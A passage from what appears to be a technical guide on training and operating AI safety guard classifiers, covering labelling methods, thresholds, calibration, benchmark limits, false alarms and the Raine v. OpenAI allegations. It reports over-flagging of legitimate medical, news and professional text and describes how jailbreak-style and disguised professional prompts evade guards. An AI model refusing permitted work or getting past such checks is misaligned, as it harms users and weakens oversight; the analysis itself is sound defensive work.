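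The resulting 13,997 pairs were spread very unevenly across categories. Of the 6,769 unsafe prompts, 3,915 concerned criminal planning, 166 concerned illegal weapons and only 89 concerned self-harm. After Meta set aside a quarter of the data for testing, about 67 self-harm prompts remained for training. So few examples can't teach a network what suicide is, but Meta made Llama Guard by further training Llama 2, a language model that had presumably learned this already. The examples mainly had to teach it what Meta counted as a violation. Llama Guard's high score on self-harm answers is based on only about 24 violating test answers.

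Llama Guard also had to learn to obey the list of categories in its input. The team therefore altered some of the training examples in two ways. Suppose an answer helps someone plan a burglary, which falls under criminal planning:

1. In the first alteration, the list loses a random number of categories that the answer doesn't violate, such as sexual content. The correct verdict remains "unsafe".
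2. In the second, the list loses every category that the answer does violate, here criminal planning. The correct verdict becomes "safe".

Without the first alteration, a shortened list would always mean "safe", and the network could learn to react to the list's length. The second is needed because the right verdict would otherwise never depend on the list, and the network could ignore it. The team also shuffled the category numbers between examples, so that the network had to look up the number for criminal planning instead of memorising it.

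Meta trained Llama Guard to label help with a burglary "safe" when the list of prohibited categories doesn't cover it, so an operator who forgets a category when writing a custom list should expect little protection against that kind of content.

### Constitutional Classifiers: labels from written rules

In Anthropic's recipe, the label comes from the instruction that produced the text. Sharma and colleagues begin with the constitution, their lists of permitted and restricted content, and build the training data in several stages:

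1. A language model trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, writes questions that cover the categories in the constitution.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to each question.
3. Another language model removes accidental refusals, which would otherwise enter the data with the wrong label.
4. The team varies the texts by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, alone or in combination. The meaning stays the same, so the label does too.
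5. A language model writes further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
6. The team adds a large pool of harmless questions and answers. For this it used text from outside contractors, not its customers' conversations.

A developer who needs to cover a new danger can edit the constitution and generate new data, whereas Meta would have needed its experts to label more examples. Editing the constitution can also reduce excessive blocking. After an early version refused too many legitimate requests, Sharma and colleagues substantially expanded the list of permitted content, made other changes and retrained.

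Classifiers trained on larger subsets of the data detected substantially more jailbreaks at the same false-positive rate. Including more kinds of variation in the data generally helped too. These results are for classifiers that cover chemical weapons, a narrow domain whose rules are unusually easy to write down.

Using a model to generate labelled examples is risky because the model may not write what it was asked to write. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested a crude version of this method in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, which describes how OpenAI built its moderation service. They had a model generate twice as many examples as they already had and took each label from the request, without checking the text. Adding these examples made their classifier worse. They suspected that the wrong labels confused a classifier that already had plenty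 of good data.

The two findings are compatible. OpenAI was using GPT-3, which was much worse at writing than Anthropic's models, and a broad taxonomy with disputed boundaries. But a developer who uses Anthropic's method for a subtle rule, like the bank's, should have someone read a sample of the generated answers before trusting the labels.

### Shieldstral: yes/no questions and hard negatives

In Mistral AI's method, Calvi and colleagues convert each labelled text from existing datasets into a yes/no question with its answer. This lets them combine datasets that use different categories into a single task. They assembled about 54.1 million training samples: 45.2 million from public text datasets, 4.4 million generated by a language model, and 4.5 million with images.

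There must be fewer distinct texts than samples, because one text can produce many samples. For example, a violent message might be paired with "Is this message unsafe?" and "Does this content promote violence?", both answered "yes", and with a question about sexual content, answered "no". Any category absent from a text can produce a "no" sample, so the team repeated the "yes" samples in different wordings to balance the two answers.

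A sample like the violent message with the question about sexual content is a hard negative, an example that resembles a violation but doesn't break the rule in question. Without hard negatives, a classifier will use any shortcut that lowers its loss. Markov and colleagues found such a shortcut in the phrase "all immigrants", which occurred in 21 of their training examples, 17 of them hateful. A classifier that relied on the phrase alone would learn a score of 17/21 = 0.81, and OpenAI's classifier did sometimes flag the bare phrase as hate.

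To fix this, they filled sentence templates with contrasting subjects. "[Subject] is selfish" is hateful when the subject is an ethnic group but harmless when it is a blanket, so the model can't predict the label from the insult or the group's name alone. With 69,000 such examples, average AUPRC on hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551. The Qwen Team uses the same idea when it pairs a request for bomb-making instructions with a request for a cake recipe, so that the model doesn't treat the word "make" as evidence of harm.

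Calvi and colleagues give a language model a safe text and two closely related rules. The model rewrites the text to break the first rule but not the second, and writes a question about each. For instance, it might turn a remark about a colleague into a threat to break the colleague's arm. The answer to "Does this text threaten physical violence?" is then yes, while the answer to "Does this text describe a kidnapping?" is no. Both samples contain the same text, so only the question can explain why their labels differ.

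The team used a validation set of similar contrasts to measure the effect of each stage. The last row shows the result of merging, which combines the weights of several trained models without further training.

| Stage | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, no safety training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Public datasets added | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% |
| Generated contrasts added | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% |
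| After merging | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% |

The general model never flagged anything, so its F1 was 0, but this doesn't mean it had learned nothing about harm. After training on public data, nine in ten of its flags were correct, but it missed more than half of the violations. Its F1 was lower than the score of about 77% it would have got by flagging everything.

The generated contrasts raised F1 by 23.3 points because the model caught many more violations. Although they were meant to teach the model to separate neighbouring rules, precision fell, and the model became worse at distinguishing which rule a text broke. About 38% of the validation texts didn't break the rule in question, and the published figures imply that the model flagged roughly half of these, up from about a tenth before.

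Merging models repaired most of the damage. The final model blends the model trained on all the data (60%), the model trained only on public data (30%), and a general instruction-following model (10%). It wrongly flags about one in eight texts that don't break the rule. Adding only the general model raised F1 from 84.4% to 84.6%, so nearly all of the improvement came from adding the more cautious public-data model.

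Calvi and colleagues attribute the gains to generalisation, because the validation categories differ from those in training. However, the same language models wrote both the training contrasts and the validation set, so the familiar style may have helped the classifier. Shieldstral also did well on the separate test set, for which the team used different language models, and this result is better evidence of adaptability.

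### Annotators who disagree

All three recipes assume that each text has a correct label. For some texts people don't agree on one, and hate speech is a common case. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three reasons why annotators disagree, each of which needs a different response:

- An annotator may misunderstand the task. Clearer instructions and quality checks should help.
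- The policy may be ambiguous. A ban on "offensive language", for example, doesn't settle whether a history lesson may quote it. Somebody has to rewrite the rule.
- People may hold different values. More precise wording won't remove this disagreement, so the developer has to decide whose view counts.

The researchers looked for these causes in 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by the same 123 people. They fitted a small set of rules to each person's ratings and compared each set with rules fitted to safety experts' ratings.

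Some annotators marked an answer unsafe because the user had behaved badly, although their task was to judge only the answer. Labels like these train an output check to classify the prompt instead of the answer. Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The experts counted this as safe, but the instructions hadn't made that clear.

The fitted rules are only approximations. In tests on five language models acting as annotators, rules of this kind reproduced between 71% and 83% of the verdicts. Developers can still use them to decide which instructions to check first.

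*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats a label as a measurement that depends on the text, the annotator and the circumstances. In this view, some labels are more likely to be wrong than others, because hard texts and unreliable annotators make each other's effects worse. Many methods for handling wrong labels ignore how those labels came about.

Most developers settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote, which discards the record of the disagreement and can discard the consistent view of a smaller group. Wróbel and colleagues kept this information when they trained their Polish classifiers. More than 1,500 volunteers gave over 60,000 ratings to 6,885 texts, and each text's label for a category was the share of its raters who had chosen that category.

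Binary cross-entropy works with fractional labels without modification. Suppose 66% of annotators call a text hateful, so y = 0.66. A score of 0.66 then gives a loss of 0.64, the lowest possible for this label, while a score of 0.99 gives a loss of 1.57. With a majority vote, the label would be 1, and training would push the score towards 1 even though 34% of the annotators disagreed.

The shares are rough because each text got only seven or eight ratings on average. For testing, Wróbel and colleagues counted a text as a violation if at least 60% of its annotators had labelled it one. If the whole population were evenly split over a text, eight random annotators would still reach that threshold about 36% of the time.

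The classifier's threshold in these tests was 0.5. A text that 55% of annotators flagged could therefore get a score of 0.55, exactly matching the annotators, and still count as a false alarm. This mismatch probably hurts results for hate more than for clearer categories, and it may explain part of the low F1 for hate that the team attributes to subjectivity.

### Datasets with clashing definitions

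Combining datasets creates a similar problem even when every annotator has followed the instructions. Suppose one dataset labels any description of a weapon as unsafe, and another labels only instructions for making one as unsafe. A description without such instructions is then labelled 1 (unsafe) in the first and 0 (safe) in the second, and a classifier that can't tell which dataset it came from is trained towards a score in between.

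One solution is to give the classifier the rules that applied to each example. Nandwana and colleagues kept every dataset's own categories and definitions when they trained Roblox Guard. Calvi and colleagues included a level of strictness in the instructions, for example strict for jailbreak collections and lenient for answer-quality ratings. The classifier can then learn different definitions without contradiction, but any mistakes in the original labels remain.

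The other solution is to label everything again under one taxonomy. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), the team relabelled nine safety datasets because translating their old labels had introduced mismatches and noise. Three language models from different companies labelled each example independently. The team accepted a label only if all three agreed on the verdict and the categories, which settled 20,133 examples. Annotators then received the disputed examples, along with strict definitions and standard examples.

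This is a sensible way to use annotators' time, but agreement between three models doesn't prove they are right. Models trained on much the same internet text may mislabel the same examples, and no annotator would see those examples.

### Labels from another language model

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers increasingly have a language model label the examples and train a smaller model on those labels. Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) wanted guard models that could run on ordinary processors. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, they used Llama Guard 3 to label about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets and trained several small models to reproduce the labels. They used the datasets' original labels only as a check.

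Llama Guard 3 scored highest in a comparison of possible teacher models, but its F1, averaged equally over the categories, was only 0.517. It was therefore often wrong, and a student model that copies it will copy its mistakes. The team overrode some of its labels, for instance when it labelled a request "safe" in a collection that contained only harmful requests.

The teacher model must not label the test set, because its labels can overstate the student's accuracy. Suppose the teacher is right about 90% of texts and the student agrees with it on 95%. The student scores 95% against the teacher's labels, but its true accuracy could be as low as 85%. Cruz Filho and colleagues used 6,361 test prompts with labels from other sources and removed exact copies of them from the training data.

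The students did about as well as their teacher on adversarial prompts but worse on ordinary harmful ones. Among the students that write their verdicts, the smallest wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.8% for the teacher, but the team had set aside only 600 such prompts, so this is a difference of about six prompts. The only training choice that clearly mattered was rebalancing, which keeps common categories from crowding out rare ones. Self-harm was again among the categories with few examples.

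Other teams report how closely a model's labels match people's. Nandwana and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Roblox's policy experts and found a recall of 90.4% and a false-positive rate of 9.3%. They used GPT-4o as the reference for the models that labelled their synthetic data. If those models were about as accurate as GPT-4o, they labelled roughly one acceptable answer in eleven as a violation in the training set. The Qwen Team combined the votes of several Qwen models and reports an F1 above 0.9 against human labels.

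A teacher model can also change labels that people assigned. In *Protect* (2025), a paper on guard models for businesses, the teacher changed about 21% of the original labels, mostly by clearing texts marked as violations. The paper presents these changes as improvements, but they could equally mean that the teacher was more lenient than the policy. Only an independent human check can establish which is true.

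Language models also disagree with one another. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label answers about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. Any two models disagreed on between 10% and 20% of the answers, even when both came from the same developer. Extrapolating from the models' labels, the researchers estimate that new human annotators could change 3,000 to 6,000 of the dataset's labels.

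Random labelling errors weaken a classifier's scores even when most labels are right. If a teacher misses 15% of a certain kind of violation at random, a student that learns the labels perfectly will score that kind at 0.85, and an operator with a threshold of 0.9 would catch none of it. Consistent errors are worse because the scores show no sign of them. If the teacher always passes polite instructions for fraud, the student will learn to give them violation scores near 0.

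Some guard models are trained on another model's reasoning as well as its labels. Nandwana and colleagues trained Roblox Guard partly on written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Removing this reasoning from the training data lowered F1 on one public collection of answers from 86.0% to 81.6% but raised it on Roblox's own test from 79.6% to 82.3%. The reasoning seems to help more with unfamiliar rules than with the rules the classifier was built for.

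### Finding rare violations

Good labels are of little use if the data contains almost no violations. When OpenAI built its moderation service, only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm. At that rate, annotators would have to read about 250,000 random prompts to find 100 examples. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the texts that people label next.

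They scored a large random sample of real traffic with the latest classifier, after masking personal information, and then selected texts in three ways:

- Some were random, to keep part of the data representative.
- Some had high scores, because they were likely violations.
- Some had scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain and a label would teach it most.

After people labelled the selected texts, the team retrained the classifier and repeated the process. In an experiment with three rounds, the team chose about 2,000 texts from 500,000 in each round. Active learning found 10 to 22 times as many violations as random selection, depending on the category. Self-harm content made up 0.09% of the randomly selected texts and 1.85% of those selected by active learning. Classifiers trained on the texts from active learning also improved more in every category than those trained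 on the random selection.

However, active learning can miss violations that the classifier confidently scores as harmless. Their scores are neither high nor uncertain, so only the random part of the selection can include them. For a rare category, that part may contain no examples. OpenAI used synthetic examples to get started and to fill such gaps.

Labelled examples from real traffic were far more useful than public or synthetic text. On a validation set from OpenAI's own service, a classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples had an AUPRC of 0.063 for self-harm. Adding the 69,000 synthetic examples raised it only to 0.086, while adding 60,000 labelled examples from real traffic raised it to 0.621. For hate, the real examples raised the AUPRC from 0.551 to 0.843. An operator with a new product can therefore start with public data but should expect to replace much of it.

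Later teams have used the same idea as OpenAI's 2022 work. *Granite Guardian* (2024), a paper on IBM's guard models, describes a first round in which people labelled about 7,000 prompt-answer pairs. The team then trained a preliminary model and reserved further human labelling for the examples that were hardest for that model.

Markov and colleagues also checked the annotators' work. Overall agreement with an auditor is a poor measure when violations are rare. At OpenAI's rate for self-harm, an annotator who marked every prompt as safe would be right 99.96% of the time. For each category, the auditors instead reviewed ten texts that annotators had labelled as violations and ten that the classifier had scored above 0.5. The first group reveals false positives, and the second gives some idea of which violations the annotators missed. Regular meetings about disputed cases led to clearer instructions.

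To find older labelling mistakes, the team split the training data into halves, trained a classifier on each half and had it score the other. The software flagged examples where the score contradicted the label. Auditors checked a random sample of these, and if more than 30% were mislabelled, people relabelled all the flagged examples.

Newer training methods often leave people out of this step. The Qwen Team also splits its data but uses a larger Qwen model to help correct the labels, and Calvi and colleagues delete any example whose label disagrees with a language model's. Deletion takes little effort and makes sense with tens of millions of samples, but it also removes examples that the annotator got right and the language model got wrong, which are the most useful for training a guard model.

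## Thresholds, false alarms and missed harms

Training determines how a guard model scores an answer, but the operator decides what to do at each score. If an answer scores 0.7 for self-harm, the operator might send it unchanged, add a helpline number, or block it. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to violate the rule and on how much harm a false alarm or a missed violation would do.

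### From a score to an action

Suppose a score p is the true probability of a violation. Let a be the harm of acting on an acceptable answer and b the harm of releasing a violating one. Acting then does (1 − p) × a of harm on average, and releasing does p × b. Acting is the better choice when

p > a / (a + b)

If an operator thinks that blocking an acceptable answer is as bad as releasing an insult, a and b are equal and the threshold for blocking insults is 0.5. If the same operator thinks that failing to show a helpline to someone who needs it is 49 times as bad as showing one needlessly, the threshold for adding the helpline is 1/50, or 0.02.

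A single category can have several thresholds, because some actions do little harm when the flag is wrong. For self-harm, an operator might add a helpline number to outputs that score at least 0.02, send those that score at least 0.3 to a human reviewer, and block only those that score at least 0.9. Thresholds can also differ between products that use the same classifier. Wrongly blocking an answer about overdoses does more harm in a reference tool for nurses than in a homework tutor for children, so the nurses' tool needs a higher blocking threshold.

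The Polish classifiers from Wróbel and colleagues show how much one category's threshold can matter. The first version flagged too much text about crime, and the team corrected the crime threshold without changing the training. On 3,000 random prompts from Polish chatbot users, the smaller model's precision rose from 67% to 78%, and its false-positive rate fell from 1.2% to 0.63%. On a separate test set made up almost entirely of crime-related prompts, its recall fell from 70% to 56%. The operator of a general chatbot may well accept this trade, but an operator mainly worried about fraud probably shouldn't.

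Few operators can quantify a and b. A more practical method is to decide what share of acceptable answers may be flagged, score a sample of acceptable answers from the product, and set the threshold so that only that share scores above it. The operator then measures recall on violating answers to see what share the guard misses at that threshold.

Confirming that a classifier has a low false-positive rate requires a large set of acceptable answers. If the classifier flags none of n acceptable answers, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% therefore takes about 6,000 acceptable answers with no false alarms.

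### When harm is rare

Even when a guard model's false-positive rate is low, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose a base model writes a million answers, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the guard model has a recall of 90%. The table compares two false-positive rates.

| | False-positive rate 0.5% | False-positive rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers caught | 900 | 900 |
| Harmful answers missed | 100 | 100 |
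| Acceptable answers wrongly flagged | 4,995 | about 500 |
| Precision | 15% | 64% |

At the higher rate, more than five of every six flags are wrong. Better recall would barely raise precision, which would reach only 17% even if the guard model caught all 1,000 harmful answers. The operator needs fewer false alarms, but raising the threshold to reduce them will usually lower recall too. Cutting false alarms tenfold while keeping recall at 90% generally takes a better classifier.

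In general, if π is the share of answers that are harmful,

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

In many test sets, about half the examples are harmful. With π = 0.5, the guard model with a 0.5% false-positive rate would have a precision of 99.4%, although nothing about the model has changed.

F1 is misleading in the same way. Majumdar and colleagues tested the general model Gemma 4 on Bluesky posts, giving it the platform's full policy. Its F1 was 0.52 on random posts and 0.92 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated. About 84% of the moderated posts did violate the policy, so a model that flagged every post in that set would have had an F1 of 0.91. Yet the published precision and recall imply that Gemma 4 wrongly flagged roughly three quarters of the acceptable posts in the moderated set, compared with under 3% in the random one.

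Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, a comparison of general models and guard models on the same texts, combines both kinds of error into one cost:

cost = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

The miss rate is 1 minus recall, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. OLMo-2-7B, a general model, missed 54% of harmful texts and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones. Qwen2.5-32B, also a general model, missed 9% and wrongly flagged 19%. Hu concludes that OLMo is the better choice when at most 5% of texts are harmful. If 5% are harmful (π = 0.05) and both errors are equally bad (λ = 1), OLMo misclassifies 12% of all texts and Qwen 18%.

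But this comparison leaves out the option of flagging nothing, which would have a loss of 0.05, less than half of OLMo's. If one text in 1,000 is harmful, flagging nothing has the lowest loss until a miss is about 200 times as bad as a false alarm. Beyond that point, Qwen has a lower loss than OLMo. The ratio λ may easily exceed 200 for a weapon recipe but almost certainly doesn't for an insult. An operator should always include "no guard model" in such a comparison.

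### Whether a score is a probability

The rule for acting assumed that a score is the true probability of a violation. A classifier is well calibrated if this holds across its scores, so that about 80% of texts scoring about 0.8, for example, are violations.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It groups verdicts by the classifier's confidence in them, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps by group size. Suppose a classifier gives 60 verdicts with an average confidence of 95% and gets 85% of them right. It gives another 40 with a confidence of 65% and gets 65% right. The error is

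0.6 × |0.85 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.65| = 0.06

Recent tests put guard models' calibration errors between about 4 and 14 points:

- *Safety Reconstructed* reports 8.75 points for its own LLaDA-Guard and 13.84 for Qwen3Guard. LLaDA-Guard works out how well a text fits the label "safe" and how well it fits "unsafe", and takes the difference as its score. It also made fewer errors with a confidence above 90% than the other guard models with comparable F1.
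- Hu found an average of 13 points for four guard models on benchmarks that had no known overlap with their training data, compared with 20.5 for general models.
- *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports 4.3 points for a guard model that gives only a label.

With a calibration error of 13 points, an operator can't read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of harm. A classifier can also have a low average error and still perform badly. OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five general models in Hu's main ranking, yet it missed more than half of the harmful texts. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless texts, and its error was only 3 points on harmful texts but 73 points on harmless ones.

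A common correction, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number, T, fitted on labelled examples. If T is 3, a score of 0.99 (a logit of 4.6) becomes 0.82. Every general model that Hu tested was overconfident. Their best values of T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and the correction cut their calibration errors by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

Temperature scaling leaves the order of the texts unchanged, so it can't fix a classifier that ranks harmless texts above harmful ones. It doesn't change verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 either, but it can change them at other thresholds. For example, a text whose score falls from 0.99 to 0.82 no longer reaches a threshold of 0.9. An operator who adopts the correction has to reset any threshold other than 0.5.

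*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* tested a guard model that reasons before its verdict and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. At a 1% false-positive rate, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall. This is a serious weakness in a guard that checks every answer, because even 1% is too high for most products.

Calibration also depends on how common harm is. Suppose a score of 0.9 is correct on a test set that is half harmful, as Hu's is. The odds of a violation there are 9 to 1. In traffic with one harmful answer in 1,000, and with harmful and harmless texts otherwise like those in the test, the odds become

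9 × 1/999 = 0.009

The probability of a violation is now below 1%, and a text would need a score of 0.999 to have an even chance of being harmful. A guard model calibrated on a public benchmark therefore has to be recalibrated on the product's own traffic before its scores are meaningful there.

### What a benchmark average hides

Mistral AI ran a broad comparison in 2026 to test its Shieldstral model. The table gives average F1 across its text benchmarks, and the rivals' figures come from The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*. The last column gives the averages that LLaDA-Guard's developers measured on six test sets. A dash means the model wasn't in that comparison.

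| Guard model | Average F1, Mistral's tests | Average F1, LLaDA-Guard's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral (3 billion parameters) | 84.9% | – |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 84.9% | – |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 84.0% | 82.8% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Safety (4 billion) | 83.3% | – |
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) | 69.1% | 75.8% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 54.7% | 74.6% |
| LLaDA-Guard (8 billion) | – | 84.9% |

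The top four models in Mistral's tests are within 1.6 points of one another, and Mistral's scoring method could account for some of that gap. *Shieldstral* averages Qwen3Guard's scores in strict and loose modes, although an operator would pick whichever mode suits the product.

The threshold probably contributes a lot to ShieldGemma's low ranking. Both teams used 0.5, which may be too high for this model. LLaDA-Guard's developers also measured AUPRC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds. On one set of answers, ShieldGemma's smallest version had an AUPRC of 90.9% but an F1 of only 26.2%. It mostly scored harmful answers above harmless ones, but too few of the harmful ones reached 0.5. An operator might get a respectable classifier from ShieldGemma by lowering the threshold.

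The benchmarks behind an average also differ greatly in size. Mistral's average includes SimpleSafetyTests, with 100 prompts, and PolyGuard, with 29,240 texts in 17 languages. Every prompt in SimpleSafetyTests is harmful, so a classifier that flags everything gets a perfect F1 on it.

Two guard models with nearly the same average score can perform quite differently. In the LLaDA-Guard paper's tests, LLaDA-Guard had an average F1 of 84.9% and WildGuard 84.8%, but LLaDA-Guard led by 7 points on real prompts from ToxicChat, while WildGuard led by almost 6 on XSTest. On PHTest, which contains harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as how to kill a mosquito, LLaDA-Guard wrongly flagged 12% and WildGuard 23%. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 5%, though its average F1 was lower, at 78.1%.

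Three of the six test sets contain only prompts, so the other three matter more to an operator who wants to check answers. Averaging only those three changes the ranking. WildGuard scores 90.4%, the largest Qwen3Guard 89.5% and LLaDA-Guard 89.3%. But in a test of how much the prompt affects verdicts on answers, about 30% of WildGuard's verdicts changed, compared with 6% of LLaDA-Guard's.

A guard model's accuracy can also depend on where the harmful part appears in the text. In the LLaDA-Guard experiments, several decoders' F1 fell sharply when the decisive words came earlier in a longer text padded with harmless filler. An average over short benchmark texts wouldn't reveal this.

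### Newly written prompts

Public benchmarks may also overstate the accuracy of guard models that saw the same or similar texts in training. Young (2025) tested this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* with 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones, most of which presented harmful requests as legitimate professional work. All ten guard models did worse on the new prompts. The largest Qwen3Guard model fell from 91.0% accuracy to 33.8%, while IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell only 6.5 points.

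Young suspects that public test prompts had leaked into the training data. That may explain part of the 57-point drop, but the new prompts also differed from the public ones in other ways. Almost half of the public prompts were harmless, including 500 ordinary conversations, whereas only ten of the new ones were. A guard model that passes nearly everything would do fairly well on the first set and very badly on the second. The new prompts were also designed to be deceptive. The result shows that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee good performance on an unfamiliar kind of request, but we can't tell from it how much of the drop came from familiarity with the test.

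Two of the guard models sometimes answered a harmful request instead of giving a verdict. Software that blocks only on the word "unsafe" would let such a request through, so an operator should treat any output other than a valid verdict as a failed check.

Scores may also fail to carry over simply because a guard model's policy doesn't cover the harms being tested. In Hu's comparison, which reuses public texts, all four guard models had fewer false alarms than the average general model, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful texts and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and it missed most of the harmful texts in the BeaverTails benchmark, which covers 14. Checking whether a guard's taxonomy covers the product's risks is quicker for an operator than running a benchmark and may be more informative.

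### Uneven errors

A classifier with an overall false-positive rate of 0.5% can raise false alarms more often for some users than for others. Some people write more often about subjects, or in ways, that the classifier has learned to associate with harm.

Dialect is the best-known example. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was written in African American English. Current guard models use different networks and data, so that figure may not apply to them. The newer comparisons don't show whether it does, because Hu gives no breakdown by dialect and Majumdar and colleagues leave bias against particular groups to future work. Operators whose users write in a minority dialect should test for this themselves.

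Mentions of identity still cause both false alarms and missed harms, at least in general models used as moderators. In an example from Hu, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both flagged a person's statement that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing. OLMo made the opposite error when it passed a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, which contains no slur. Two examples can't show how common such errors are.

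Guard models make both kinds of error in languages other than English. On the 3,000 random Polish prompts, only 13.6% of the flags from the larger Llama Guard 3 were correct, and it wrongly flagged 9.3% of acceptable prompts. Wróbel and colleagues had people judge the flags under each model's own rules, so differences in taxonomy don't explain the result. They attribute it to poor calibration on Polish.

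This may be right, but they ran no matching test in English. Llama Guard 4 had a precision of only 9% on Majumdar and colleagues' random posts, so part of the problem may be that Meta's guard models flag too much ordinary text in any language. Wróbel and colleagues' smaller model did far better on the Polish prompts, with a false-positive rate of 0.63%. But they labelled only the texts that at least one classifier had flagged, so nobody knows how many harmful prompts all the models missed.

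Stepanov and Smechov note that English-centred guard models can miss harmful text when it is translated, and that some culture-specific harms have no English equivalent. Careless typing can also lower performance. When Wróbel and colleagues altered accents, capitals and spacing in their Polish test set, their larger model's F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.69.

Guard models can misjudge fiction when they give a phrase more weight than its context. *Safety Reconstructed* revealed test prompts to guard models a tenth at a time. The scores of WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and others often jumped from low to nearly certain when a suspicious phrase appeared. The phrase "credit card details" dominated their verdicts on variants of one request, including a variant that tests whether the guard model takes account of the owner being fictional.

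Medicine has the same problem with vocabulary. The Decoder reports that a medical physicist called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unusable because his work often involves the word "nuclear". Other users said its safeguards had flagged MRI scan analysis as bioterrorism. These individual complaints don't establish how often this happens, but they illustrate how false alarms that are rare overall can fall almost entirely on one profession.

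Guard models can also wrongly flag news and public information. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1,000 posts from verified news, science, government and charity accounts, and found no violations of Bluesky's policy among them. Llama Guard 4 flagged 15.3% of the posts under its own taxonomy and 4.5% when given Bluesky's policy. The second figure is the fairer one, because a post can break Meta's rules without breaking Bluesky's. It is still more than twice the 2.0% that Llama 4 Scout, the related general model, flagged under the same policy.

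Counterspeech is hard to classify because a reply to a hateful claim often repeats the claim. Opir's labels for harmless uses, which also cover general medical information, may help. To check whether they do, an operator needs to measure the false-positive rate separately on test examples from each of these groups, because an average over all traffic would hide a few hundred wrongly flagged nurses or novelists.

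### What can follow a flag

Blocking is only one of several responses, and usually the most costly when the flag is wrong.

| Action | If the flag is right | If the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block the answer | The harmful text doesn't reach the user | The user loses a legitimate answer |
| Rewrite the text | The user gets a harmless version | The user may get an answer to a different question |
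| Show help | A person at risk sees where to turn | The user sees a notice he didn't need |
| Switch to another model | A stricter or weaker model answers | Legitimate work gets a worse answer |
| Send to a person | Somebody can consider the context | A reviewer loses time and reads a private conversation |
| Log only | The harm goes ahead, but the operator can study it | The operator stores private text for no reason |

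LLaDA-Guard can rewrite a flagged prompt. It removes the words that contribute most to the unsafe score and fills the gaps with text that fits the label "safe". On average, Qwen3Guard classified 60.7% of the prompts as safe after rewriting. But rewriting can change what the user meant. A request for the best ways to cause the end of the world became one for the best ways to understand the concept of the universe. If the flag was a false alarm, this may annoy the user more than an honest refusal.

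Switching models is already common. According to The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 automatically passed 8% to 9% of its tasks to a weaker model, and OpenAI sends emotional conversations to stricter models. The user still gets an answer, so an operator can set a lower threshold for switching than for blocking. Logging also has a drawback, because the operator retains users' data. Anthropic keeps Fable 5's inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, and for up to two years after a violation.

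Human review is the best response to an ambiguous text, but it doesn't scale well. Hu measured the effect of giving people the half of the texts on which a model is least confident. On the remaining half, the error rate fell to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, from 13.6% over all texts, but was still 24.7% for OLMo, because OLMo made many of its errors with high confidence. For a million answers, reviewing half would mean 500,000 reviews. Reviewing only the flagged answers in the earlier example would mean 5,895 reviews at the higher false-positive rate and about 1,400 at the lower one, which would take 197 and 47 hours respectively at two minutes each.

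### Raine v. OpenAI

A correct flag does not prevent harm if it leads to no action. One accusation in *Raine v. OpenAI* is that the company failed to act on such flags. Matthew and Maria Raine filed the lawsuit in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide that April.

The parents allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages to ChatGPT for self-harm. By their count, 181 of these scored above 0.5 and 23 scored above 0.9. They also allege that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that OpenAI's systems neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone.

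OpenAI denied responsibility for the death in its November 2025 court response, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides' accounts are claims, and a court would have to establish what the system recorded and did.

If the parents' figures are right, the choice of threshold wasn't the main problem, because even a threshold as high as 0.9 would have produced 23 flags. If OpenAI's reply is also right, the user did see offers of help, but the flags may have had no part in producing them, since a base model can suggest a helpline without any guard model.

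The alleged pattern also shows a weakness in judging each message separately. Twenty flags in a week from one person are much stronger evidence of danger than a single flag, even if most of the scores are moderate. An operator could count each user's flags over time and set a threshold for the count. This rule would sometimes flag a novelist or a nurse, so the sensible response to a high count is to show sources of help and have a trained person read the conversation, rather than close the account of someone who may be in danger.

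## Why a guard model can hold when the base model's refusal fails

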